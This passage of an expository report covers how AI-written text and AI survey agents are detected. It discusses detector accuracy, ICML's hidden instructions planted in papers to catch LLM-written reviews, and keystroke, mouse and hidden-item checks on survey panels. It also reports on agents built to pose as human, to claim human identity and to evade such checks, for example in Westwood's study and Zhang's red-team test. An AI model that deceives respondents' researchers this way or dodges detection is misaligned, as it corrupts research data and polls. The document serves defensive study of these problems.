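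Wang and colleagues compared detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of AI responses caught against the share of human responses wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

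The table gives the best result among six existing detectors, then the result for SPABD, a method that Wang and colleagues devised. The agentic rows show averages across the four modes.

| AI use and detector | PhD students | Social media | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full generation, best existing | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Revision, best existing | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Agentic, best existing | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
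| Agentic, SPABD | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Existing detectors could identify fully generated text and partly detect revised text, but were close to chance on text from agents. One of them, the trained classifier RADAR, scored 0.25 on fully generated answers to the PhD survey, meaning it usually rated the human answer as more likely to be machine-written than the generated one. Wang and colleagues did not test Pangram or GPTZero.

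SPABD uses four cues from a respondent's whole set of answers, rather than their wording: the length of the shortest answer, how much the lengths vary, how closely answers echo their questions, and how many questions the respondent answered. In the mental health survey, people typically answered two of the ten open questions, while agents following the portrait freely answered all ten.

Five responses known to be human are enough for SPABD to score each cue. Suppose five people answered 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6 questions. The median is 3, and the median distance from it is 1. A respondent who answered 10 questions is 7 times that distance above the median, so the cue scores 7. SPABD does the same for the other cues, counting only differences in the direction expected of AI, and takes the highest of the four scores, so an agent has to look human on every cue to avoid detection.

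This raised the mean AUROC in agentic settings from 0.61 to 0.75, and SPABD beat the best existing detector in 11 of 12 settings. The comparison favours the older detectors, since Wang and colleagues picked the best of six for each setting. The agents also had a real respondent's answers to copy, which few cheats have. When the researchers gave an agent no portrait and told it only to skip a few questions and vary the length of its answers, SPABD reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the mental health survey.

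The method would be hard to use on product reviews. It needs several answers from each person, and its mean AUROC fell to 0.66 when Wang and colleagues removed half of the questions. The human examples must also come from the same survey, since the mean fell to 0.65 when they came from a different one.

An AUROC of 0.75 is also less useful in practice than it sounds. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people, SPABD caught 27.7% of the agents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. If 1,000 of 10,000 respondents were agents, it would flag 277 agents and 450 people.

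### Removing a review or asking about it

The base rate matters even for a much better detector. Suppose a site runs 10,000 reviews through a detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text.

| | 10% AI-written | 1% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI-written reviews flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Human reviews flagged | 180 | 198 |
| Total flags | 1,080 | 288 |
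| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 31% |

If the site deletes every flagged review, in the first case it removes 900 AI-written reviews and loses 180 genuine ones, which some sites might accept during an obvious attack. In the second case it removes only 90 AI-written reviews and loses 198 genuine ones, which is hard to defend. The site seldom knows which case it is in.

A warning followed by human review is fairer to genuine writers only if the reviewer has evidence beyond the text. Suppose the site passes the 288 flagged reviews to a moderator who can judge only from the text and does no better than a coin toss. The moderator removes about 45 AI-written reviews and 99 human ones. This halves the number of removals, but only 31% of them are correct, the same share as without the moderator.

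The second check has to use different evidence, such as an order record or the writer's answers to questions about the product. If it failed nine in ten of the AI-written reviews and one in ten of the human ones, the site would remove 81 AI-written reviews and about 20 human ones, so four in five removals would be correct. A real customer who had help from a chatbot might well pass, which most readers wouldn't mind.

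The warning should also go privately to the writer or the moderator. A public "possibly AI-generated" label immediately damages a review's credibility, and if 1% of reviews are AI-generated, most of the labels would be wrong.

### Peer review at ICLR 2026

In scholarly peer review, researchers assess each other's papers before a conference or journal accepts them. The organisers know who the reviewers are, so there is little doubt that a real person is responsible for each review. They can also set rules on AI and punish people who break them.

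The reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, became a public controversy when Pangram estimated that AI had written 21% of them. Only 9% of the papers were more than half AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Saha and colleagues advise caution about the 21% estimate, because detectors label some human-written reviews as fully AI-written when a model has only polished them.

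ICLR did not adopt the estimate. Its policy allowed reviewers to use AI but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for the content. In November 2025 the conference announced that it would use detectors to decide which papers and reviews to examine more closely. Because detectors can produce false positives, it would reject papers only if a senior member of the programme committee found concrete evidence such as invented references.

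In its March 2026 retrospective, ICLR said it had run two detectors on all of the more than 75,000 reviews. When both labelled a review entirely AI-generated, the organisers told the area chair, the researcher overseeing that paper, who could count it as one sign of low quality. Reviewers repeatedly flagged for low quality lose their place in the reviewer pool. ICLR did not publish how many reviews both detectors flagged, so Pangram's figure cannot be checked against its statements. At least three people checked each case before a paper was rejected over invented references, and the retrospective describes a way to appeal those rejections, but it describes no appeal channel for reviewers.

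Gusev's study suggests that AI-written reviews can be a problem even when each one is competent, because they tend to repeat the same criticisms. A paper has several reviewers so that they notice different problems. Gusev used a language model to list the criticisms in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. The average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Across those two years, pairs of reviews that MELD flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. Polishing human reviews with a model raised their overlap by only 0.5 points, so similar wording explains little of the gap. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, and Gusev does not claim that AI caused the whole increase.

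### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

ICML, another large machine learning conference, enforced its AI policy in 2026 without using detectors. It assigned each reviewer to one of two rules. The conservative rule banned language models. The permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the work. ICML did not assign the conservative rule to anyone who had strongly preferred the permissive one.

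*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how conference organisers caught reviewers who broke the rules on LLM use. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the paper to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the form, the review would usually contain the phrases. Most models tested shortly before the submission deadline followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

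The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers subject to the ban. A person checked each of these reviews, in case the reviewer had only noticed the instruction and mentioned it. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers, who had agreed to review as a condition of submitting their own work. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews.

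This is far stronger evidence than a detector's score. The organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance of even one coincidental match among all the reviews covered by the ban. Agarwal and colleagues report that some reviewers wrote in to accept responsibility, but they give no number of appeals and describe no appeal process. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject all of an offending reviewer's papers and does not provide a way to appeal either. The rejections also affected any co-authors.

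The method caught only careless copying. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that it flagged about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. In a later anonymous survey of reviewers who were under the ban and had not been caught, 22.5% admitted using a language model. In a sample of reviews of papers under the ban, Pangram classified only 52.2% as human-written.

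These figures measure different things. The hidden phrases reveal pasted output, the survey covers any AI use, and Pangram classifies the finished text by how it reads. Reviewers may have under-reported their AI use, or Pangram may have misclassified some reviews. But its ratings did reflect a real difference between reviews written under the two rules. Among reviewers whom the organisers randomly assigned to a rule, it rated 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive rule.

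NeurIPS also hid instructions in its 2026 papers, and some reviewers noticed them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found a hidden instruction after converting a PDF to a Word document. He assumed the authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers and rejected their paper. He withdrew the objection when he found another hidden instruction in a second paper. The phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a human might easily write, so a match with such a phrase alone is much weaker evidence than a match with ICML's random pairs.

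This approach relies on peer reviewers having to give a chatbot the paper if they want it to write their review. Shops could not easily copy it, because someone who wants a chatbot to write a fake kettle review only has to type a sentence.

### False accusations

The best-known evidence of bias concerns people writing in a second language. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and others in which detectors based on predictability disproportionately flagged English essays by non-native writers. A limited vocabulary can make a person's own writing more predictable.

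Bias against non-native speakers depends on what the detector measures. SPABD doesn't measure fluency, and in the PhD survey it flagged 0.6% of non-native respondents and 2.4% of native ones. In the mental health survey it flagged non-native respondents more often, but there were only ten of them. Wang and colleagues still recommend having a person review flagged responses instead of rejecting them automatically, and checking how often each group gets flagged.

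Saha and colleagues calculate that even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 75 wrongful accusations among the 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025, and a rate of 3% would produce 2,250. The higher figure assumes that AI had polished every review, since their 3% rate applies only to polished text. In their tests on reviews written without AI, Pangram labelled none as AI and GPTZero labelled 1%. Both rates might be higher on new reviews, because the detectors may have been trained on the old reviews used in the tests.

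NeurIPS cited internal and external audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, and when it ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, all scored below 50%. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text "mixed", and Pangram now sells a model that estimates how much AI editing a text has had. But the 3.1% and 3.4% of polished reviews that Saha and colleagues counted as errors were labelled "AI" rather than "mixed".

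NeurIPS used Pangram to enforce a rule that papers in its 2026 position paper track be substantially human-written. It rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, normally without appeal. It rejected 77 of them on the score alone, because Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text in each. The others had lower scores and further evidence, such as a declaration that the authors had used no AI.

Another 123 submissions scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors could appeal. To appeal, they had to supply a version history from before and after AI edited the paper, and show that the edits added no new substance.

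## Checking how an answer was entered

The version history that NeurIPS requested from authors who appealed is evidence of how a text was written, regardless of how it reads. Survey researchers collect similar evidence while respondents are answering. Many recruit through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), whose members answer surveys for pay. The researchers worry that members paste in a chatbot's answers or have an AI agent complete the whole survey.

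### Typing and pasting

A survey page can run a short program that records the time of every key press, copy and paste, and sometimes saves the pasted text. The researcher compares this log with the finished answer. Typing 60 words takes more than 300 key presses, so if the log shows 12 presses and one large paste, the text came from somewhere else. The researcher may then exclude the answer, refuse payment or look more closely at the rest of the session.

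*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports on three studies with 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. A tool flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and researchers checked each flagged log by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted answers that pointed to AI or another outside source, despite measures to deter this. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether the text came from a chatbot, a friend or the participant's own notes.

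A single paste is weak evidence of AI use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy, and 30.7% of those who were free to copy and paste did so at least once. Xu and Malkin therefore flagged people only if they had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, had pasted at least once for every open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic five-minute survey, these rules flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. One person had pasted "Ask ChatGPT", which comes from a pop-up in ChatGPT, and deleted it before submitting. But Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm who had used a model.

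Honest people can fail these checks too. Some write long answers in a word processor in case the page crashes, then paste them in. Dictation software and predictive keyboards can enter a whole phrase with few key presses. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, flagged typing that was unusually fast or evenly paced, but allowed for autocomplete.

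Other parts of the log are less useful. A page can record when the respondent switches to another browser tab, but people also switch tabs to read a message. Xu and Malkin found that using frequent switching as a sign of AI use missed many suspected AI users and flagged many other people. Completion time did not help either. Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes and everyone else about six, but that difference could be due to chance.

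### Transcription and composition records

Someone can read a chatbot's answer from a phone and type it into the survey, so that the key presses are real even though the chatbot wrote the words. Xu and Malkin acknowledge that their rules would miss this, but they doubt that anyone would bother, since retyping an answer saves no time. That is plausible for a survey that pays $1.25, but copying also saves the effort of thinking of an answer, which matters more for an essay or a long professional review.

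Some writing tools keep a fuller record of how a document was written, either by saving dated versions or by logging each insertion and deletion so that a reader can replay the writing. An editor who sees 400 words appear at once can ask the author where they came from. People composing a text tend to pause, delete false starts and move sentences around, while people copying one tend to work steadily from beginning to end. However, an author who types up a handwritten draft will also work steadily. Xu and Malkin suggest studying typing rhythms and counting backspaces, but do not develop a test based on either.

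A composition record is more useful for defending a writer than for accusing one, because a long history of revisions supports the writer's account, while a missing history or one with few revisions has many innocent explanations. The record also shows which sentences the writer deleted and when they worked, which they may not want to reveal. Device attestation could help show that a record came from a genuine device, but not that the person typing thought of the words.

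### Mouse movement and risk scores

A page can also record the cursor's path and speed. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, describes a test by his employer, Prolific, in which 125 people took a survey and five AI agents took it 25 times each. People averaged 85 mouse movements per page, while most agents made between six and ten. A rule based on mouse tracking caught 94% of the agent sessions and passed 96% of the people.

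The researcher has to set a new threshold for each survey, because how much people move the mouse depends on the questions and the layout. Someone answering on a phone has no mouse, and someone who navigates by keyboard because of a disability may hardly move the cursor.

Google's reCAPTCHA v3 works in the background and scores each session from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person). It uses the visitor's behaviour and history, but Google does not fully disclose how. The researcher chooses a threshold and excludes responses that score below it. In Gordon's test, a threshold of 0.9 caught 96% of agent sessions but also flagged 7% of the people. Privacy software that hides a visitor's history could plausibly lower an honest person's score.

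### Attention questions and tests of ability

An attention question contains an instruction to choose a particular answer, to check that respondents are reading. Researchers usually exclude people who fail. These questions were a reasonable defence against careless people and simple bots, but language models follow written instructions well. In Gordon's test, people passed 86% of the time and agents 68%.

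In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on three small open-weight models. They ran the agents 600 times on their own survey, and the agents passed the attention checks in every run they completed. The agents could not see pictures, but they did well on questions about them by relying on image descriptions and file names in the page's code.

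When Panda and colleagues replaced the pictures' text descriptions with meaningless labels, the agents' accuracy fell sharply on the picture questions and close to chance on the picture attention check. But blind respondents need the descriptions, which their screen readers read aloud. Three of the models tested could see the page, and the change had less effect on the only one of them that finished the survey.

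Some checks ask for something that few people can do, such as writing code in an old programming language, and treat a correct answer as a sign of AI. Researchers call these reverse shibboleths. Gordon's versions caught only 47% of agent sessions and wrongly flagged 31% of people. But a version with several parts was the second most effective of the 12 tests that Zhang and colleagues tried, so effectiveness depends heavily on the question. People who know the answer or look it up can be mistaken for AI.

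Visual illusions had a similar cost. Three of them together caught every agent session in Gordon's test but flagged 29% of the people.

Answers to open questions can also suggest AI use. When Xu and Malkin asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 people, many of whom chose a friend or relative. Such an answer is a reason to look at a response again, but it would be unfair to exclude someone for that alone.

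### Items that only software can see

A researcher can put text or a tick box in the page's code and hide it from people. If a respondent ticks the box or obeys the hidden text, software probably read the page. ICML used the same principle when it hid phrases in papers.

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested hidden items and other checks on nine agents. They ran each agent 40 times on a survey that 3,242 people on Prolific had already taken. Three agents combined an open-weight model with free software, two combined a commercial model with the same software, and four were fully commercial products. The researchers told all nine to pose as human and ignore embedded commands.

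An invisible tick box caught between 3% and 100% of runs, depending on the agent. One hidden instruction caught every run by the five agents that used the free software, but none by the four commercial products. Paste logging caught every run by two of the commercial products, and reCAPTCHA caught every run by the other two. No single check caught every run, but the hidden instruction, paste logging and reCAPTCHA together would have caught all 360.

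Rilla and colleagues also found that the agents' written answers differed from people's far more than their timing did. But they compared the average agent with the average person, so this result does not show how often a detector would misjudge an individual.

Hidden items can also flag real people. A screen reader may read the hidden text aloud, and a blind respondent who follows the instruction will look like a machine. Form-filling software might tick a box its user never saw.

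### Asking whether AI helped

The simplest check is to ask respondents whether they used AI. Xu and Malkin did this, telling respondents that their answer would not affect their pay. No Prolific respondents said they had used AI, although the paste rules had flagged some of them. On MTurk, 38.8% said they had, but some may have been clicking at random.

AI agents disclosed AI use more often. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial agents on versions of the survey 270 times. Gemini refused every time because the consent form called for human answers. Perplexity finished 28 surveys and disclosed AI use in 27, and Claude finished 35 and disclosed it in 34. Claude refused all 30 times when the survey explicitly asked people not to use AI. But when Rilla and colleagues told agents to pose as human, only one of the nine regularly admitted to being AI, in 40% of its runs.

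A "yes" does not show how much a participant used AI. Someone who used it only to translate the questions may say so and be removed from the study, while someone who used it to generate every answer can say "no" and stay in. Asking what participants used AI for would help to separate these cases, at least among those who answer honestly.

### Supervised and video sessions

Researchers can watch people respond by recording the screen or webcam, asking for spoken answers, or holding a live interview. If they see a participant consulting a chatbot, they can stop the session or discard the answers. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) consider live video sessions with spoken answers the strongest form of verification, but warn that these sessions need much more staff time and raise privacy concerns.

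Legitimate participants may lack a webcam or a private room, and people with speech difficulties may struggle to answer aloud. Some people may be less frank about sensitive subjects when a stranger is watching. A supervisor can also miss a chatbot on a second device outside the camera's view.

Researchers have more control when participants answer in person. For *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, participants answered in a supervised session on computers locked to the questionnaire website. This is good evidence that the people in the room gave the answers, but researchers lose the low cost and wide reach that attract them to online surveys.

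### Requests and barriers

Researchers can also try to prevent AI use. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of a task that involved summarising scientific abstracts. Some workers were asked directly not to use a language model, some were asked only to use their own words, and some were asked neither. Within each of these groups, some could not copy and paste, some saw the abstract as an image, and some faced no barrier.

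The researchers estimated AI use with a text classifier. Their estimate fell from 27.6% with no request or barrier to 15.9% when they combined a direct request with an image. Asking workers to use their own words had almost no effect. The 27.6% figure may not apply to opinion surveys, because models are especially good at writing summaries, which workers find laborious.

The measures had drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, and a ban on pasting removes one of the best signs of AI use. Researchers cannot rely on confessions instead, since only 11 of 31 workers identified through other strong signs admitted using a model.

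Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for 51 people on MTurk, with poor results. Of these people, 29.4% gave useless responses, such as "yes" to an open question, and 13.7% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the recording program. At least 27.5% may still have used AI. Xu and Malkin recommend asking people not to use AI but still allowing pasting, so that the researcher can log it. When they tried such a request on Prolific, suspected AI use fell from 8% to zero, but with only 50 people in each group, the drop may have been due to chance.

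### Westwood's agent

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) described an AI agent that could complete a whole survey. Westwood gave the agent a new fictional identity for each trial, including an age, income and political party. OpenAI's o4-mini model chose answers to match the identity and the agent's earlier answers. A separate program could then enter each answer, imitating human typing and mouse movements.

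The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, making ten errors in 6,000 trials (20 questions put to each of 300 fictional people). Westwood's larger total of 43,800 counts every evaluation in the study, including opinion questions with no right answer, so the 99.8% does not apply to it. The agent also declined 97.7% of the reverse shibboleths and said in every trial that it was human.

To save time, Westwood generated the main sets of answers without the program that imitates typing and mouse movement. The 99.8% is therefore strong evidence that attention questions no longer work, but it provides little evidence about session records. Westwood demonstrated the full process on a survey page but did not send the agent into a commercial panel.

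Even a few agents could change the result of a close poll. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. He estimated that completing a typical survey would cost about five cents, compared with a payment of $1.50.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a panel. Platforms such as Prolific keep records of each member's devices and behaviour across many studies, so an agent would need to build a credible history. Westwood partly anticipates this objection, acknowledging that an attacker would need panel accounts and an invitation to the poll, and does not claim that agents dominate panels.

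Westwood and Samuel Frederick later published an audit, presented as evidence of "real and substantial" contamination. It covered one platform and identified AI use from typing speed and pasting, according to Zhang and colleagues. Rothschild and colleagues argue that the audit shows no sign of the usual measures against AI use, so the rate it found is probably higher than a careful researcher would see. They also say that it does not separate people who use chatbots from agents that act alone. This is a serious problem for estimating the number of agents, because a person pasting from ChatGPT can fail both the typing-speed and pasting checks. It matters less to a researcher who only wants unaided human answers.

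Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code and that the audit did not include its questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. The complaint about the code is only partly right, because Westwood published the code that generates the answers. To prevent misuse, he withheld the scripts that enter them into a live survey. Other researchers can therefore check the 99.8% figure but cannot easily test how well his agent imitates a person's typing.

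### The test of Prolific's checker

In April 2026, Prolific employees and outside researchers released a study of how many agents were taking surveys, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026). According to its abstract, the study recruited 5,200 people in 13 groups from ten platforms and found a rate of 11–16% on MTurk and no more than 1% elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) gives slightly different details. It reports that the study flagged about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 from 12 companies, though some of those "companies" were different groups from the same platform.

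The flagged responses were generally poor and looked more like they came from older scripted bots than from language models. Three chatbots that the researchers ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure of quality.

The main evidence for the checker is an earlier test in which it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of 124 completed by people. A perfect score in a sample this small still leaves room for error. If the checker wrongly flags a proportion *p* of people, its chance of flagging none of 124 is:

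(1 − *p*)^124

A checker with an error rate of 2.4% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time, so the test puts an upper limit of roughly 2.4% on the error rate at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, the checker would still get a perfect score more than a quarter of the time.

The same calculation gives a limit of about 2.4% on missed AI surveys, but only for the mix of agents in the test. Prolific ran 25 surveys each with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent it built to avoid detection. For any one of these agents, detecting all 25 surveys is compatible with a miss rate of up to 11%. The test gives no limit for agents that Prolific did not try.

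The people in the test were also Prolific members with high approval ratings, so the researchers assumed they were human without watching them respond. The larger study suggests that false positives are rare. The checker flagged fewer than 1% of the 4,800 respondents, so if most of them were human, it cannot have wrongly flagged many more than 1% of the humans. But the study can't show how many agents the checker missed, because those agents were counted as people.

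Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside Prolific could verify the results because the company had not given external researchers access to the checker. He had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. Gordon says that Prolific's customers can add the checker to their surveys, but the method is proprietary, and seeing its output is not the same as testing it on agents one has chosen.

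Prolific has some reason to keep the method secret, since an attacker who knew it could design an agent to evade it. A neutral organisation could test the checker without revealing how it works. Slides from an April 2026 industry event, published by Quirk's (2026), describe a planned contest of this kind. Judges at MIT would mix responses from 500 people with 500 from each competing agent and give them to detection companies without saying which were which. If a detector flagged none of the 500 people, the upper limit on its false positive rate would be about 0.6%.

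### Commercial interests in the dispute

Prolific funded the April study and sells access to its own panel, so it benefits if customers believe that panels contain few agents and that its checker catches them. Gordon and one other author work for the company. Rothschild used to advise it, and the remaining authors are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them. Gordon and Rothschild also co-wrote the reply to Westwood, with three others, and the 2025 study on preventing AI use. Westwood mentions no commercial interest of his own in the October 2025 draft of his paper.

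In an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive Bradley (2026) used the April study to argue that panels like Prolific's are better value than marketplaces that resell respondents from many sources. Bradley also advertised a guarantee that refunds twice the cost of any response found to come from an AI agent. The guarantee shows that Prolific has some confidence in the checker, but Prolific pays nothing when an agent goes undetected.

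In May 2026, PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply by Rothschild and colleagues. The rejection and the group's ties to Prolific don't show whether their objections are right, but researchers with less at stake needed to check both sides' estimates.

### What researchers have measured in live panels

Zhang and colleagues, all based at universities, published such a check in October 2026. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person, where research assistants could be sure no agent was answering. They kept five that few of these people failed and that caught many commercial agents: typing patterns, a reverse shibboleth, two hidden instructions and reCAPTCHA. Then they ran the survey on seven platforms.

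| Respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

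The 2.4% in the table is a measured rate (five of the 211 people failed), and it matches the upper limit for Prolific's checker only by coincidence. It may be slightly too low for people in general, because Zhang and colleagues used the same group to choose the tests. This group did not differ significantly from Prolific in the statistical test, but MTurk was far worse than every other platform. MTurk announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

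A failure does not prove that an agent took the survey, because people at home can look up answers or paste text, which the people tested in person had little chance to do. This helps explain why estimates for the same platform vary so widely. On MTurk, Xu and Malkin flagged 83.7% of respondents with rules designed to catch chatbot use, Zhang and colleagues flagged 41% with a mixture of tests, and Gordon and colleagues flagged 11–16% with a check for automated software. The studies also recruited differently and at different times.

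Suspect responses can change a survey's results. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among those who failed a test and 1.04 among those who passed. MTurk respondents rated it much more acceptable than people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the flagged responses.

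Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could avoid detection. Six agents failed every time; their designers did not know the tests. Another agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, passed the four tests it faced in every run. Its designer did not try to get past reCAPTCHA, to avoid breaking browser terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

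Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that large numbers of undetected agents are unlikely, because nobody could make money with them. Rilla and colleagues are less confident that cost will remain a barrier, since anyone with a suitable computer can run their open-weight agents for the price of electricity. But those agents failed a hidden-instruction test every time. None of these studies demonstrates an agent that is both cheap and able to pass varied tests its designer has not seen. Most of the agents tested date from early 2026 or before, however, and newer models may do better.

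The cost argument also applies only to people who want the survey fee. Someone trying to influence an election poll could accept a loss. Even at $6.23 each, the 52 fake respondents in Westwood's largest example would cost about $324. Getting 52 accounts into the panel and selected by the pollster would be harder, and no study has yet measured how often anyone succeeds.

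## How review platforms check purchases and accounts

Like survey panels, review platforms make cheating harder by requiring accounts that look trustworthy. They also have evidence that survey pages lack. A shop can check whether an account bought the product it reviewed, and a platform can see what else the account has reviewed, which other accounts reviewed the same things and when those reviews arrived.

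### From submission to publication

When Mei submits her kettle review to Amazon, software checks it before any shopper can read it. Amazon says the signals it uses include links to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history. Most reviews appear straight away. Amazon blocks reviews it is confident are fake and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who look for more evidence. It can also stop an account from reviewing, close the account, or sue the people behind it.

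Tripadvisor (2025) reports that in 2024 its software passed 87.8% of submissions, rejected 7.3% and sent 4.9% to moderators. Staff moderated 13.5% of all reviews before or after posting, so much of their work probably concerned reviews already online.

Yelp also uses software that weighs hundreds of signals to decide which reviews to recommend. It does not recommend reviews that give too little detail or come from people with undisclosed ties to the business. Yelp recommended about 70% of the 22 million reviews it received in 2025.

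Readers and businesses can report a review after it appears. Businesses flagged 601,000 Trustpilot reviews in 2024 and consumers flagged 92,000, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Businesses have a motive to report criticism, so a flag from one is a reason to check the review but doesn't prove that it is fake.

Platforms can also warn readers without deleting anything. Yelp put 363 alerts on business pages in 2025 after finding either many suspicious positive reviews from one internet address or reviewers with possible ties to a group that trades reviews. It added 128 more after receiving evidence that somebody had offered payment or other rewards.

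Honest reviewers may find it hard to challenge a decision. Yelp does not let any employee override its recommendation software for an individual business. This rule helps stop advertisers from buying favourable treatment, but it also means a genuine customer cannot persuade staff to recommend their review.

### Verified purchases

A verified-purchase label means that the platform has matched the reviewing account to an order. It is good evidence that somebody paid for the product through that account, but it does not show that this person used the product, wrote the review or felt free to criticise.

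The British consumer group Which? (2022) contacted agents who recruited Amazon reviewers through Facebook. Reviewers chose a product and bought it with their own money, and the agent promised a refund once they had posted a five-star review. The order, payment and delivery were all real, so a purchase check would not detect the arrangement.

*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) studied this trade on a larger scale. Between March and October 2020, it found about 23 Facebook groups a day in which sellers sought reviews. The groups averaged 16,000 members and 568 requests a day, or roughly 13,000 requests a day across all groups. Most sellers used PayPal to refund the price, sales tax and PayPal's fee, and some added a commission.

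A reviewer who gets a refund only for giving five stars may well be a distinct person who used the product and wrote every word, but the refund makes their judgement unreliable. Free products create a similar pressure, though He and colleagues distinguish refunds for five-star reviews from schemes in which reviewers disclose the gift and may give any rating. Disclosure lets readers take the gift into account.

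A seller can also pay somebody who has already bought the product. TechSpot, another technology news site, describes a suspect review from a verified Amazon customer. The review was still online two weeks after a complaint, and the product had gained 100 more five-star ratings by then. Amazon required reviewers to have spent at least $50 there in the previous 12 months. That rule hinders new accounts, but a seller can get around it by approaching past customers.

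In another scheme, a seller places orders through accounts it controls and ships empty boxes to create delivery records. The seller gets most of the money back.

Purchase checks still make fake reviews more expensive. Suppose a kettle sells for £30, costs £10 to make and £3 to post, and the shop takes £4.50 in commission. If the seller refunds a reviewer who buys the kettle, each review costs the seller £17.50, plus any fee paid to the reviewer. If the seller places the order itself and posts an empty box, the review costs £7.50. On a site with no purchase check, the seller avoids both costs.

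The purchase check is a stronger barrier to attacks on competitors than to fake praise for a seller's own products. Somebody who wants to leave a verified one-star review of a rival's £30 kettle must pay the rival for it, unless they can return it. On Amazon, He and colleagues saw sellers buying only positive reviews, and they suggest this cost as one reason. Lerman and colleagues found that unverified Trustpilot reviews became more negative after OpenAI released new models. The two studies cover different platforms and years, but both results are consistent with attackers posting where they don't have to buy anything.

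### Open platforms and customer-only platforms

Some sites, such as a hotel booking site that emails a form after each stay, accept reviews only from people with a matching order. Others let anyone with an account review any business. Trustpilot publishes both kinds of review and labels the verified ones, which made up 59.8% of the reviews that Lerman and colleagues studied.

Sites that accept reviews only from verified customers keep out fake reviewers who will not pay for an order, but they also exclude some people with relevant experience. A diner who paid in cash may have no order on record. A wheelchair user who could not get into a restaurant has no order either, nor does a prospective tenant whom a letting agent turned away.

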